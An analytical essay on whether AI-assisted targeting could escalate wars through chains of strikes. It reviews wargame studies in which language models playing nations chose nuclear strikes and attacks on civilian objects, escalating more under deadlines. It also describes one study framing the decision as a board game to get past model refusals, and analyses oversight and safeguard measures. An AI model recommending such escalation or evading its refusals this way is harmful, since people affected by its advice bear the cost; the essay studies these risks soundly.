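A broader objection is that crossing a line seldom leads to disaster. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare because leaders hold back when the stakes are high. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane and the United States chose not to retaliate. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed drone attack killed three American soldiers, but the United States and Iran did not go to war. Nor did they go to war after Iran's large missile and drone attack on Israel that April.

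This evidence is strong on how wars begin, which is the question Lin-Greenberg asks, but weaker on a chain of strikes within a war already under way. The RAND researchers find that the pressure to escalate is lower before anyone has fired. Once losses mount, victory seems more necessary and leaders accept risks they would have refused at the start. Some steps are also hard to reverse, because a government that has begun bombing a new kind of target rarely stops while the war goes on. Restraint in a crisis therefore doesn't guarantee restraint weeks into a bombing campaign, although leaders still make the decisions.

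### Strikes that arrive before the message

Governments at war often communicate through intermediaries, which takes time. Suppose an adversary's warning about a red line takes 12 hours to reach the people who approve strikes, and each strike in the meantime has a 1% chance of crossing that line.

| Time between strikes | Strikes before the warning arrives | Chance that at least one crosses the line |
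|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1 | 1% |
| 1 hour | 12 | 11% |
| 10 minutes | 72 | 52% |
| 3.6 minutes (400 a day) | 200 | 87% |

The percentages assume that each strike is an independent risk, which probably makes them too high. Two hundred strikes on similar trucks in one valley are more likely to all stay below the threshold for escalation or all cross it. Whether the attacker heeds warnings matters more. If 72 strikes were spread over 36 days and the attacker ignored every warning, the total risk would be the same 52%. A fast campaign is more dangerous only if a slower one would have given someone the chance to heed a warning and change course.

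Lin-Greenberg writes that restraint requires direct or indirect communication between rivals, and an arrangement that lets both claim success. The attacked country's leader may want to offer such an arrangement after the third strike, but 30 more may land before the offer arrives. The attacker's government may also want to stop, but its officers may still be working through recommendations they received before it decided to stop.

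Many military planners would argue instead that speed can limit escalation. A fast campaign may destroy the enemy's ability to respond and end the war within days, which leaves less time for errors, new participants and growing anger. O'Connor counts the American invasions of Grenada and Panama in the 1980s and the 1991 Gulf War among relatively swift successes. If speed shortened a war from a year to a week, the lives saved could far outweigh the risk in the table.

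The RAND researchers doubt that this works against a determined enemy. In the cases they studied, an opponent facing an attempt to dominate it more often escalated in turn, by prolonging the war or exploiting a weakness on the other side. Dominance was easiest to achieve against states with weak conventional forces and no nuclear weapons, where escalation was the least concern to begin with. Speed isn't always necessary either. NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999 intensified gradually, although nobody had planned this, and Serbia eventually gave in.

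### Automation on both sides

If both sides automate, a machine may also produce the adversary's response, which the discussion so far has assumed comes from people. The worst outcome people fear is a "flash war", a term that Paul Scharre, the analyst who commented on Directive 3000.09, helped popularise in his 2018 book *Army of None*. In a flash war, each side's systems respond to the other's faster than people can follow, and a small incident becomes a large battle before any leader has decided to fight one.

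Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, explain why states might build such systems even though they fear the result. As weapons get faster, there is less time to deliberate, so each side feels pressure to adopt systems that are always on and react by reflex. They compare this to unarmed combat, in which fighters think somewhat as they size each other up but then strike and block on trained reflexes, because thinking would slow them down. They also expect "normal accidents", which become almost inevitable when a system's parts are closely linked, fast and hard to see into.

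James Johnson argues in *Delegating strategic decision-making to machines* (2020) that decision-support tools will also be destabilising if they replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. Empathy matters here because somebody has to imagine the situation from a frightened opponent's side to notice that the opponent is trying to stop.

#### The flash crash of 2010

The term "flash war" comes from the flash crash of the American stock market on 6 May 2010. That afternoon, the Dow Jones index fell hundreds of points in minutes, to nearly 1,000 below its opening level, then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly.

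The two federal market regulators published a joint reconstruction of the crash that September. A large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, in a market that was already volatile. The program set its pace by the volume of trading in the previous minute, and took no account of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. In one stretch of 14 seconds, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to rise. Others have disputed how much the large sale mattered, and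 American prosecutors later charged a trader in London with contributing to the crash by placing fake orders.

The sale program sold more when trading activity rose, although its own sales had caused some of that activity. Military software could make the same error if it counted the calls and movements after a strike as signs of new targets. If two opposing sides used such software, each side's strikes could increase the activity that the other's system detected.

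In other ways war is more dangerous than the market. The exchange could pause trading for everyone at once for five seconds, but no neutral body can pause the weapons of two countries. A missile strike also can't be undone, whereas the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices after the crash.

But war also differs from trading in ways that make a flash war less likely. Traders' programs placed orders without human approval, whereas a decision support system needs an officer's approval, so the exchange of fire can go no faster than officers approve it. Aircraft and missiles also take time to arrive, and forces run out of them. In 2010 many firms' computers withdrew from the market as prices swung, which made the crash worse because sellers could no longer find buyers. But if a military's systems stop firing because the situation has become unclear, the battle gets smaller.

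Cyber conflict, where software already acts in milliseconds, offers some evidence about escalation. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn 2025) examines a list of 48 propositions about cyber conflict compiled by three other researchers. According to that list, individual actions happen at network speed, but campaigns and strategy move more slowly, and conflict has escalated within cyberspace but not yet out of it. Fast machines have therefore coexisted with slow political decisions for years. This offers limited reassurance about physical strikes, because most cyberattacks do small and reversible damage, and a government can more easily wait a week to respond to a stolen file than to a destroyed barracks.

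Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, finds a good deal of hype in claims that military AI will transform relations between rival powers. The flash-war argument could also be called hype as long as it rests on an analogy, and researchers have used two sets of wargames to look for better evidence.

#### RAND's wargame with thinking machines

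In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND team led by Yuna Wong used a wargame to explore a conventional conflict in which countries had AI and autonomous systems as well as crewed ones. Players could set how autonomously their systems operated, and they handed more control to the machines to signal that they were committed to the fight.

The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. This makes a crisis harder to control, because a player who increases autonomy to show resolve also relies more on systems that are likely to miss the opponent's attempt to back off.

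The RAND team calls the work exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. One game can show that an outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. Measuring the effect of speed would require many groups to play the same crisis, some with fast systems and some with slow ones. Players in a wargame also know that nobody will die. League and Dawson, who study wargaming at an American national laboratory, note that games give players a strong bias towards action, which real leaders don't have.

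The game resembles Maven less than its title suggests. Its autonomous systems could act at machine speed, whereas an officer must approve Maven's recommendations. The result applies to Maven only to the extent that this approval has become a formality, which needs separate evidence.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled experiment, a set of crisis games run in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The researchers randomly varied what players knew about a rival power's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the strategies players chose, which is evidence against the idea that leaders will panic merely because a rival has adopted AI. This doesn't contradict RAND's result, because the players were reacting to information about a rival's AI, not to a rapid series of strikes.

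### The war in Iran

The 2026 war is the hardest case for both sides of the argument. American forces used AI-supported targeting on a large scale, and the conflict widened and dragged on. O'Connor reported that by late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz, which was effectively blockaded.

The largest step in the escalation came directly from political leaders. President Trump ordered the attack, and the targets hit in the first 24 hours included Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Anyone who approves the killing of a head of state knows that the other side will treat it as a grave escalation. Killing Khamenei would probably have brought a severe response even if the other thousand strikes had been spread over a month. As noted earlier, few of the first day's strikes can have depended on one another.

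Software may also have influenced the decision to attack by making leaders overconfident. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war proved otherwise. If he is right, fast targeting made a deliberate escalation look easier than it was. That effect of AI is plausible and serious, but it is different from an adversary misreading a series of strikes. It is also one expert's judgement, and confirming it would require records of what Trump and his advisers expected Maven to achieve.

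In July, Admiral Cooper told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of designated targets had been "mostly exhausted", according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, but American strikes continued into the autumn. This suggests that leaders continued the war for their own reasons rather than because the target list kept growing. But once the old list had run out, further strikes required new targets, and the results of earlier strikes are an obvious source. If chains of AI-recommended strikes have occurred in this war, they are more likely to have occurred after July than in the opening assault.

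Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from the same campaign. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, warns of unintended escalation and notes that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days. She works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Her figure shows the pace of the strikes, but she doesn't identify any Iranian action that resulted from it. Matthew Fecteau, an American army officer writing in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), replies to critics that analysts, lawyers and commanders still decide on every strike. But he worries that time pressure could lead them into groupthink, so that they check whether the model's reasoning is consistent but not whether the target is right.

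On 24 November, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, Gholamhossein Darzi, told the Security Council that rapid advances in technology increase the risk of escalation and miscalculation. He also accused the United States and Israel of using AI as an instrument of aggression. Iran is a party to the war, and O'Connor, who reported the speech, mentions no particular strike that led Iran to widen it.

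There appears to be no documented case, in Iran or elsewhere, of a conflict escalating through a chain of AI-recommended strikes, but militaries disclose so little that one could have occurred without becoming public. To establish whether this happened in Iran, investigators would need to match each Iranian escalation with the strikes just before it and find out whether the software had proposed those strikes because of earlier ones. American records could show this, but only Iranian records would show which strikes Iran's leaders saw as crossing a line and whether they would have reacted differently to the same strikes at a slower pace.

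## What language models recommend over successive turns

Without records from a real war, researchers have studied escalation by having language models play the leaders of rival countries. These simulations resemble a chain of strikes in that each recommendation changes the situation in which the model makes the next one. If a model recommends a blockade on day three, its input on day four includes the blockade and the other side's response. Past moves usually stay in the input for many turns.

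A model that escalates in a wargame may be following up on its own earlier move or reacting to the opponent, the wording of its instructions, or a deadline. Researchers can tell these causes apart only by changing one and holding the others fixed.

A longer game is also more likely to include an extreme choice simply because it has more turns. If two models each have a 2% chance of recommending nuclear use on any turn, at least one will do so in 55% of 20-turn games, even though neither is becoming more aggressive. To show that early moves make later ones worse, researchers need evidence that the rate per turn rises during a game.

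### Eight simulated nations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model each play a nation with its own history and goals over 14 simulated days. Each day, a nation could take up to three actions, plus messages, from a list of 27 that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. A separate model summarised the consequences, and the next day's input included this summary and, in most cases, the record of past actions. The team ran the simulation ten times for each of five models in each of three opening scenarios (an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral one).

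Each action had a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary business, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear weapons. The table shows the neutral scenario, in which no attacks had occurred at the start.

| Model | Average daily score per nation | Violent actions per simulation | Nuclear actions per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
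| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model safer and better at following instructions, so it doesn't represent the products people use. The score can also mislead because it adds up a model's actions. GPT-4 took no violent actions, but it scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat because it took about three times as many actions overall.

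No model de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. Escalation scores ended higher than they started, but most of the increases were too small to rule out chance. GPT-3.5's score rose most clearly, from 10.2 to 26.0. In some runs the score jumped by more than 50% in a single day, and Rivera and colleagues found no pattern that would have predicted these jumps.

The first day gives the best clue to what caused the escalation. In the neutral scenario, nations had no earlier actions to react to that day, but their average scores were already positive. The initial escalation must have come from the instructions, which gave some nations conflicting goals, or from the model itself. From the second day on, each nation was reacting to its own earlier actions, those of seven others and a written summary, so the design can't separate their effects. It also can't test the effect of deadlines, because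 every game had the same length.

### Changing the instructions

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B. They either changed the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, or added fewer than 50 words to the instructions. They ran each version ten times.

| Change | Average score | Score on the last day |
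|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 11.1 |
| Lowest temperature | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation before acting | 2.8 | 6.5 |

An instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others cut the average by 28%, and nuclear actions fell from about six in ten simulations to none. A short summary of research on escalation cut the average by only 8%.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They changed only a few words in their experiment, so it does show that a few words can have a large effect. But the last day's score was still about double the average or more in both changed versions, so the changes lowered the level of escalation without stopping its rise. They also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, and a nation that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

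Wording that looks harmless can also make a model more aggressive. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a fixed history of nine rounds and asked them only for the tenth and last move. The model advised the only side with nuclear weapons, and its instructions said that the leadership expected to win. When that side was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40% of 30 runs. The rate rose to 93% when an added sentence told it to write all its analysis in English, the language of the prompt. When the added sentence asked for Japanese, the rate was 37%.

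A model can give different recommendations when asked the same question in the same words. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 separate nuclear-policy scenarios, in thousands of versions, and asked each question five times. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation. On 24% of those questions, a model recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others.

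These were single questions, so a stray answer could not affect later ones. In a game of many turns, a nuclear threat that a model makes one time in five would become part of the game's history, and both sides would respond to it from then on. This could explain some of the sudden jumps in the older experiment and why a lower temperature helped, though neither team tested this.

### Civilian harm over a simulation

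*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) is the study closest to targeting. It covers 90 simulated crises in three regions, using GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. The models again played nations over many turns, but Drinkall recorded what they attacked and how much civilian harm they accepted.

All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law of war forbids. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.5 such attacks per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.9. The average number of simulated civilian casualties that the models accepted rose by about two-thirds, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

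If real recommendations followed this pattern and a commander approved a campaign after seeing the expected harm of the first few strikes, the strikes would soon exceed the level of harm the commander had approved. But the rise doesn't show that recommending some harm made the models more likely to recommend more. The simulated opponents had also had time to attack by the later turns, and a model might treat a more harmful strike as justified against a more dangerous enemy. Separating these two explanations would require running the same game against an opponent that never escalates.

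Drinkall calls the work a proof of concept and does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

### What deadlines did

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in 21 simulated nuclear crises totaling 329 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention.

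The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Each description corresponded to a number on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. A return to the starting positions counted as 0, a major conventional offensive as 80 and a tactical nuclear strike as 450.

Nine games had no deadline but were limited to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory won. In both kinds, a side could win sooner by gaining a large enough lead. The table's win counts exclude games that models played against themselves.

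| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2's behaviour changed much. The median of its most extreme action per game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning). Its average action rose less evenly than it appears to in the table. Games with a deadline lasted 11 turns on average, so a single action of 950 near the end would add about 86 points to a game's average.

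Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadline can't be fully separated from that of the scenario. The games without a deadline concerned an alliance or a shift in world power, while those with one included an enemy about to launch a nuclear attack and an enemy plotting to overthrow the government. In the nuclear attack scenario, the model was told that success required "decisive nuclear action", so GPT-5.2 may have been following that instruction more than reacting to the deadline.

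Two details suggest that the deadline helped cause the escalation. In one scenario with a deadline, a contest for mining rights, the instructions contained no threat to the nation's survival and no mention of nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still went at least as far as a tactical nuclear strike in both of its games in that scenario. On the last turn of one, it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". But the instructions also made the contest winner-take-all, which is a reason to gamble even without a deadline.

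In one game about the survival of the government, GPT-5.2 was still choosing a conventional offensive on turn 18. On turn 19, with the deadline at turn 20, it chose a series of nuclear strikes. The scenario was the same on both turns. Less time was left, but the military position had also changed.

Gemini, GPT-5.2's opponent in that game, predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional force, because it had often threatened more than it carried out. The record of 18 turns was accurate, but it did not reliably predict what GPT-5.2 would do at the end.

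#### Experiments that vary only the horizon

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) better isolates the effect of knowing when a game will end. Each of four models played 20 games under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 320 games. Under the basic rules, 65% of games ended in war. When the players also knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, all 80 games did, and Anthropic's Sonnet went from no wars to a war in every game. Adding more rival powers raised the overall war rate to 81%, and letting the players communicate lowered it.

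Game theory predicts something like this in many repeated games. On the last turn, neither player has to fear later punishment, so attacking becomes more attractive. If both players expect this, they have less reason to hold back on the turn before, and so on back to the start. A model that has learned this reasoning could attack without anything resembling panic. The result concerns the effect of knowing when the game ends, so it doesn't show whether three turns are worse than thirty.

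Knowing about the time horizon doesn't always make a model more aggressive. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) studied repeated games in which players could cooperate or betray each other. An OpenAI model cooperated in 91% of the decisions where its stated reasons mentioned the time horizon and in 84% of its other decisions. The effect of a deadline probably depends on the model and on what the rules reward at the end of the game.

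GPT-5.2 was also included in Touchent's test, where no further turn followed a decision. It launched a nuclear strike in every English-language run, whether its side was losing, level or winning. This is consistent with GPT-5.2 escalating when there is no next turn. But the opponent in that test had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, which may explain the strikes instead.

### Separating the model's own moves from the opponent's

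None of these researchers changed only the model's own earlier recommendation. Each design can isolate something else.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What the design can isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Model, opening scenario | The effect of the opening scenario |
| Elbaum and Panter | Instructions, randomness | The effect of wording and of randomness |
| Drinkall | Model, region | Differences between models and regions |
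| Payne | Model, scenario and deadline together, random accidents | The effect of one past move, through the accidents |
| *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* | Known end, number of powers, communication | The effect of a known end |
| Touchent | Language, strategic position | The effect of wording and position, with the past fixed |
| Jensen and colleagues | Country advised, added sentences | The effect of wording, with no earlier recommendations |

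The accidents in Payne's games come closest to an experiment on a single past move. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a harsher one. Only the model that chose the original action knew that the harsher one was an accident.

Accidents in the games could help show how a model's own past moves affect its later choices. Suppose a model chooses to move nuclear weapons forward in two similar positions, and in one of them an accident turns this into a nuclear test. Both sides move at once, so the model makes its next choice before it has seen any reaction to the test. If that choice differs between the two games, the difference would show how the model's own past move affected it. Comparing the opponent's next choices would show the effect on the other side. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, but with only 21 games there are few close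 matches to compare.

The models' written reasons suggest that they can use an unintended move to justify a further one. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent might now believe it was willing to "escalate unpredictably", and treated this as an opportunity. However, a model's stated reasons may not be what led to its choice.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares language models with human participants in the same geopolitical scenarios over two rounds. Every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and the human participants' choices also became more severe. Models in other simulations may therefore escalate partly because the crisis is getting worse, as people would.

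A small change to Touchent's method could directly test the effect of the model's own moves. Researchers could write two versions of one fixed history that differ only in whether the strike in round three was recommended by the model itself or by an adviser it has since replaced. They could also vary whether the opponent retaliated and whether one round or ten remained, for a total of eight versions. At 30 runs per version, the test would take only 240 questions per model.

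### Objections to the simulations

#### Menus and rules that reward force

Including nuclear war in a list of actions could lead a model to choose it. Jensen and colleagues tested this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose that option in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all the areas of nuclear policy tested, models that chose it made 40 proposals of their own. At least one of two experts matched 28 of these to the answer the same model had given most often from the original list. Of the other 12, eight were more restrained or cooperative than that answer and four were more forceful. The list therefore seems to have distorted the answers somewhat, mostly towards force.

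The rules of a game may affect models' choices more than the available options do. Payne offered eight kinds of concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. But territory went to whichever side took the more escalatory action, so a side that conceded would usually have lost territory, and a model playing to win had little reason to concede. In a real crisis, a concession might bring a ceasefire, which the game didn't reward.

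Payne also reports that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of the same games, counting every action at 450 or above. Two actions above that level are threats against cities in which nobody fires a weapon, so some of those games may have involved only nuclear threats. When Jensen and colleagues asked models single questions about escalation, the models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers and recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

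#### Invented crises

Studies that use fictional countries leave out much of what real advisers would know. This could greatly affect the results, because Jensen and colleagues used real countries and found that, in the same scenario, 31% of answers involved a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual nuclear policies.

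A fictional framing can also get around a model's safeguards. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. Results obtained this way overstate what those models would recommend to someone who asked them directly. But a military that wanted a planning tool would choose or configure a model that doesn't refuse.

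Rivera and colleagues accept that their prompts probably affected the results, but reply that military users would also give a model goals and a history. Their reply justifies testing models with goals, but it doesn't make any one invented goal representative.

#### No human approver

In all the multi-turn games, the model's choice took effect at once, whereas an officer using a decision support system could reject the model's recommendation. If officers rejected the most extreme recommendations, those moves would never enter the record, and the later turns would be different.

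How much an officer's review would help depends on which recommendations the officer rejects. An officer would probably notice a recommendation to use nuclear weapons. A gradual rise in accepted civilian casualties, of the kind Drinkall measured, would be harder to notice, particularly for someone affected by automation bias. Researchers could test this by having a person accept or reject the model's recommendations during the game and comparing the results with those of the model alone. They would also need a third group of people playing without a model, to see whether its advice makes people more or less aggressive.

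#### Models that newer ones have replaced

Companies have since released successors to all the models in the older studies and most in the newer ones. The percentages therefore describe particular versions and shouldn't be used to estimate how a military's current models would behave. Even two models from the same company, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, behaved very differently in the same game in 2024.

The results show that testing a model in one setting may not reveal how it behaves in another. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have concluded that it was too restrained. A newer model's behavior may not depend on deadlines in this way, but a test with a single time limit couldn't show that.

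### What doesn't carry over to target-ranking software

The models in these experiments had to decide what a country should do. Software that ranks targets has narrower tasks, such as identifying probable launchers and finding which aircraft could reach them first. It doesn't choose between negotiating and attacking or bluff an opponent. The rates of nuclear use and civilian strikes in these studies therefore can't be used to estimate how often Maven ranks the wrong building or adds an unnecessary strike.

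Another difference is that a language model reads an account of what it recommended before, while a computer-vision program that marks vehicles in a video does not receive its earlier results unless its designers feed them back into it. If they do, the risk comes from errors in the data, such as a wrong label that nobody corrected, and may have nothing to do with reasoning about resolve or reputation.

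Language models and ranking programs also respond differently to deadlines. GPT-5.2 became more aggressive when it was about to lose a game. If a launcher will drive away in ten minutes, a ranking program may move it up the list because someone gave the time available a certain weight. Engineers can inspect and change that weight, but they can't find a comparable setting inside a language model.

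A reassuring result from a simulated crisis would be no better a guide to AI-recommended strikes than an alarming one. A model that always recommended restraint in the simulation could still summarise a damage report wrongly, causing the next missile to be fired at an empty warehouse.

The studies are more relevant to the language functions Maven has acquired, because users can ask those for courses of action. If an officer asks for options after a failed strike in the same conversation as the first request, the model's input includes the earlier recommendation. It also includes a deadline if the officer adds that the target will be gone in ten minutes. Nobody appears to have published a test of how either affects a military system's recommendations. Jensen and colleagues point out that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare model and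 needs separate testing. To test chains of strikes, researchers would have to present the same second target once after a successful first strike, once after a failed one and once with no first strike.

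## Measures that interrupt a chain of strikes

A military can interrupt a chain of strikes by requiring the commander to decide again, requiring someone to identify the next target again, limiting each reviewer's workload, or giving the adversary a way to ask what is happening. Each measure takes time, requires staff or causes the military to miss targets. A measure can also fail because it slows people down without giving them new information.

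### Approvals that expire

If every approval expires once the weapon has hit or missed, a second strike always needs a new decision. This keeps later strikes from going beyond what the commander accepted, as they did in the quarry example. But the new decisions take up the commander's time. If 400 strikes in a day lead to 120 proposals for a second strike, and each proposal takes five minutes to explain and decide, the commander spends ten hours on them.

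A less time-consuming rule lets an approval cover another shot at the same target with the same weapon. The approval ends when the target, place or weapon changes or new people arrive. If a third of the 120 proposals are repeats of this kind, the approval work falls to under seven hours. Software can't easily check for new arrivals, so an officer has to make that judgement in a hurry.

Expiry does nothing about a wrong identification. A colonel who reads the same mistaken record twice will probably approve the same mistake twice.

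### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army tried a kind of pause during the invasion of Iraq, after one of its Patriot batteries shot down a British jet. Patriot is an air-defence system that links a radar, a computer and missile launchers. Its computer followed rules that engineers had written, so it was automated but did not use modern AI. The system needs a person's permission to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it.

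A Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's encrypted friend-or-foe signal had failed, probably without any warning in the cockpit. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used, and the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

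The crew had about a minute to decide. The British inquiry judged that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators found that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules, and was not negligent.

Commanders then had units put their launchers on standby but leave the computers in automatic mode, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes this safeguard from the point of view of an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any launch.

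On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the computers were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor had no missile to hit, and its seeker found a Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot, Nathan White. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its investigation. It blamed operators for mistaking the jet for a missile, as Ricks reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had fired on an aircraft.

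The F/A-18 shootdown tests the safeguard, although it was not a second strike in the sense used here, since the Tornado shootdown did not prompt it. In Hawley's account, the standby order added a step but no new source of information. The step was also ambiguous, because the same command prepared a launcher and let it fire. Semi-automatic mode would have kept preparing and firing separate.

The conditions made false alarms likely. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. If the computer had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. The board called for giving operators more control, supported by new displays, software and training. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years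 of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculates that two of the 11 American engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. He also describes a culture of "trusting the system without question".

After the second shootdown, the Air Force imposed a much stricter safeguard, barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask, so Hawley considers that this effectively removed Patriot from combat. The restriction did no harm that time because Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

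The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that tests of new software still produced similar incidents, especially when events departed from the script. Other air defences have the same problem. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American F/A-18 and nearly hit another. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* traces the failure to many causes, some of them systemic.

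### A fresh identification from a different source

Identifying the target again before the second strike can stop an error from carrying over, provided the new identification uses different evidence. If 5% of identifications are wrong and an independent check catches 80% of those errors, 1% of identifications are still wrong. If the check uses the same faulty record, all 5% are still wrong. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which half of the errors come from a record that both identifications use.

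| Check before the strike | Wrong targets left per 1,000 | Chance of at least one in ten strikes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 40% |
| Independent source | 10 | 10% |
| Half of the errors shared | 30 | 26% |
| Same faulty record | 50 | 40% |

The last column assumes that errors occur at random across targets. In a real chain they may cluster, because one wrong label can affect several strikes.

The check takes up a sensor that could be used elsewhere, and it will sometimes wrongly rule out a genuine target, as the earlier example of a hurried second look showed. It is also easy to overrate, because two programs with different names may query the same database. A unit could test for this by planting known errors in its training records and counting how many the check catches. If it catches none, the second source isn't independent of the first.

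Assigning damage assessment to people who didn't choose the target serves a similar purpose. An analyst who argued that a vehicle was a launcher will tend to see a damaged launcher after the strike. A different analyst could assess the damage during the unlabelled viewing suggested earlier. At 400 strikes a day and 15 minutes each, this would take 100 hours of work a day, or 13 people working eight-hour shifts.

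Separating the analysts also loses knowledge, because the first may recognise a truck from three weeks of watching the site. The second analyst could write an opinion before talking to the first, which keeps most of the benefit of separation. Separate teams help much less if both start from the same software's summary.

### Caps and warnings

Capping the number of recommendations each reviewer checks per hour relieves the time pressure. With a cap of eight, a reviewer has an average of seven and a half minutes for each one. If the software proposes 12 an hour, 32 proposals in an eight-hour shift must go to another reviewer or be dropped.

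The cap works only if nobody strikes unreviewed targets. Commanders also have to choose which targets to drop, because otherwise the software's ranking will determine it. No military appears to have published such a cap. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, suggests giving several officers authority to approve targets and letting a busy cell pass targets to another. This also protects review time, but it sends decisions to people who know less about the area.

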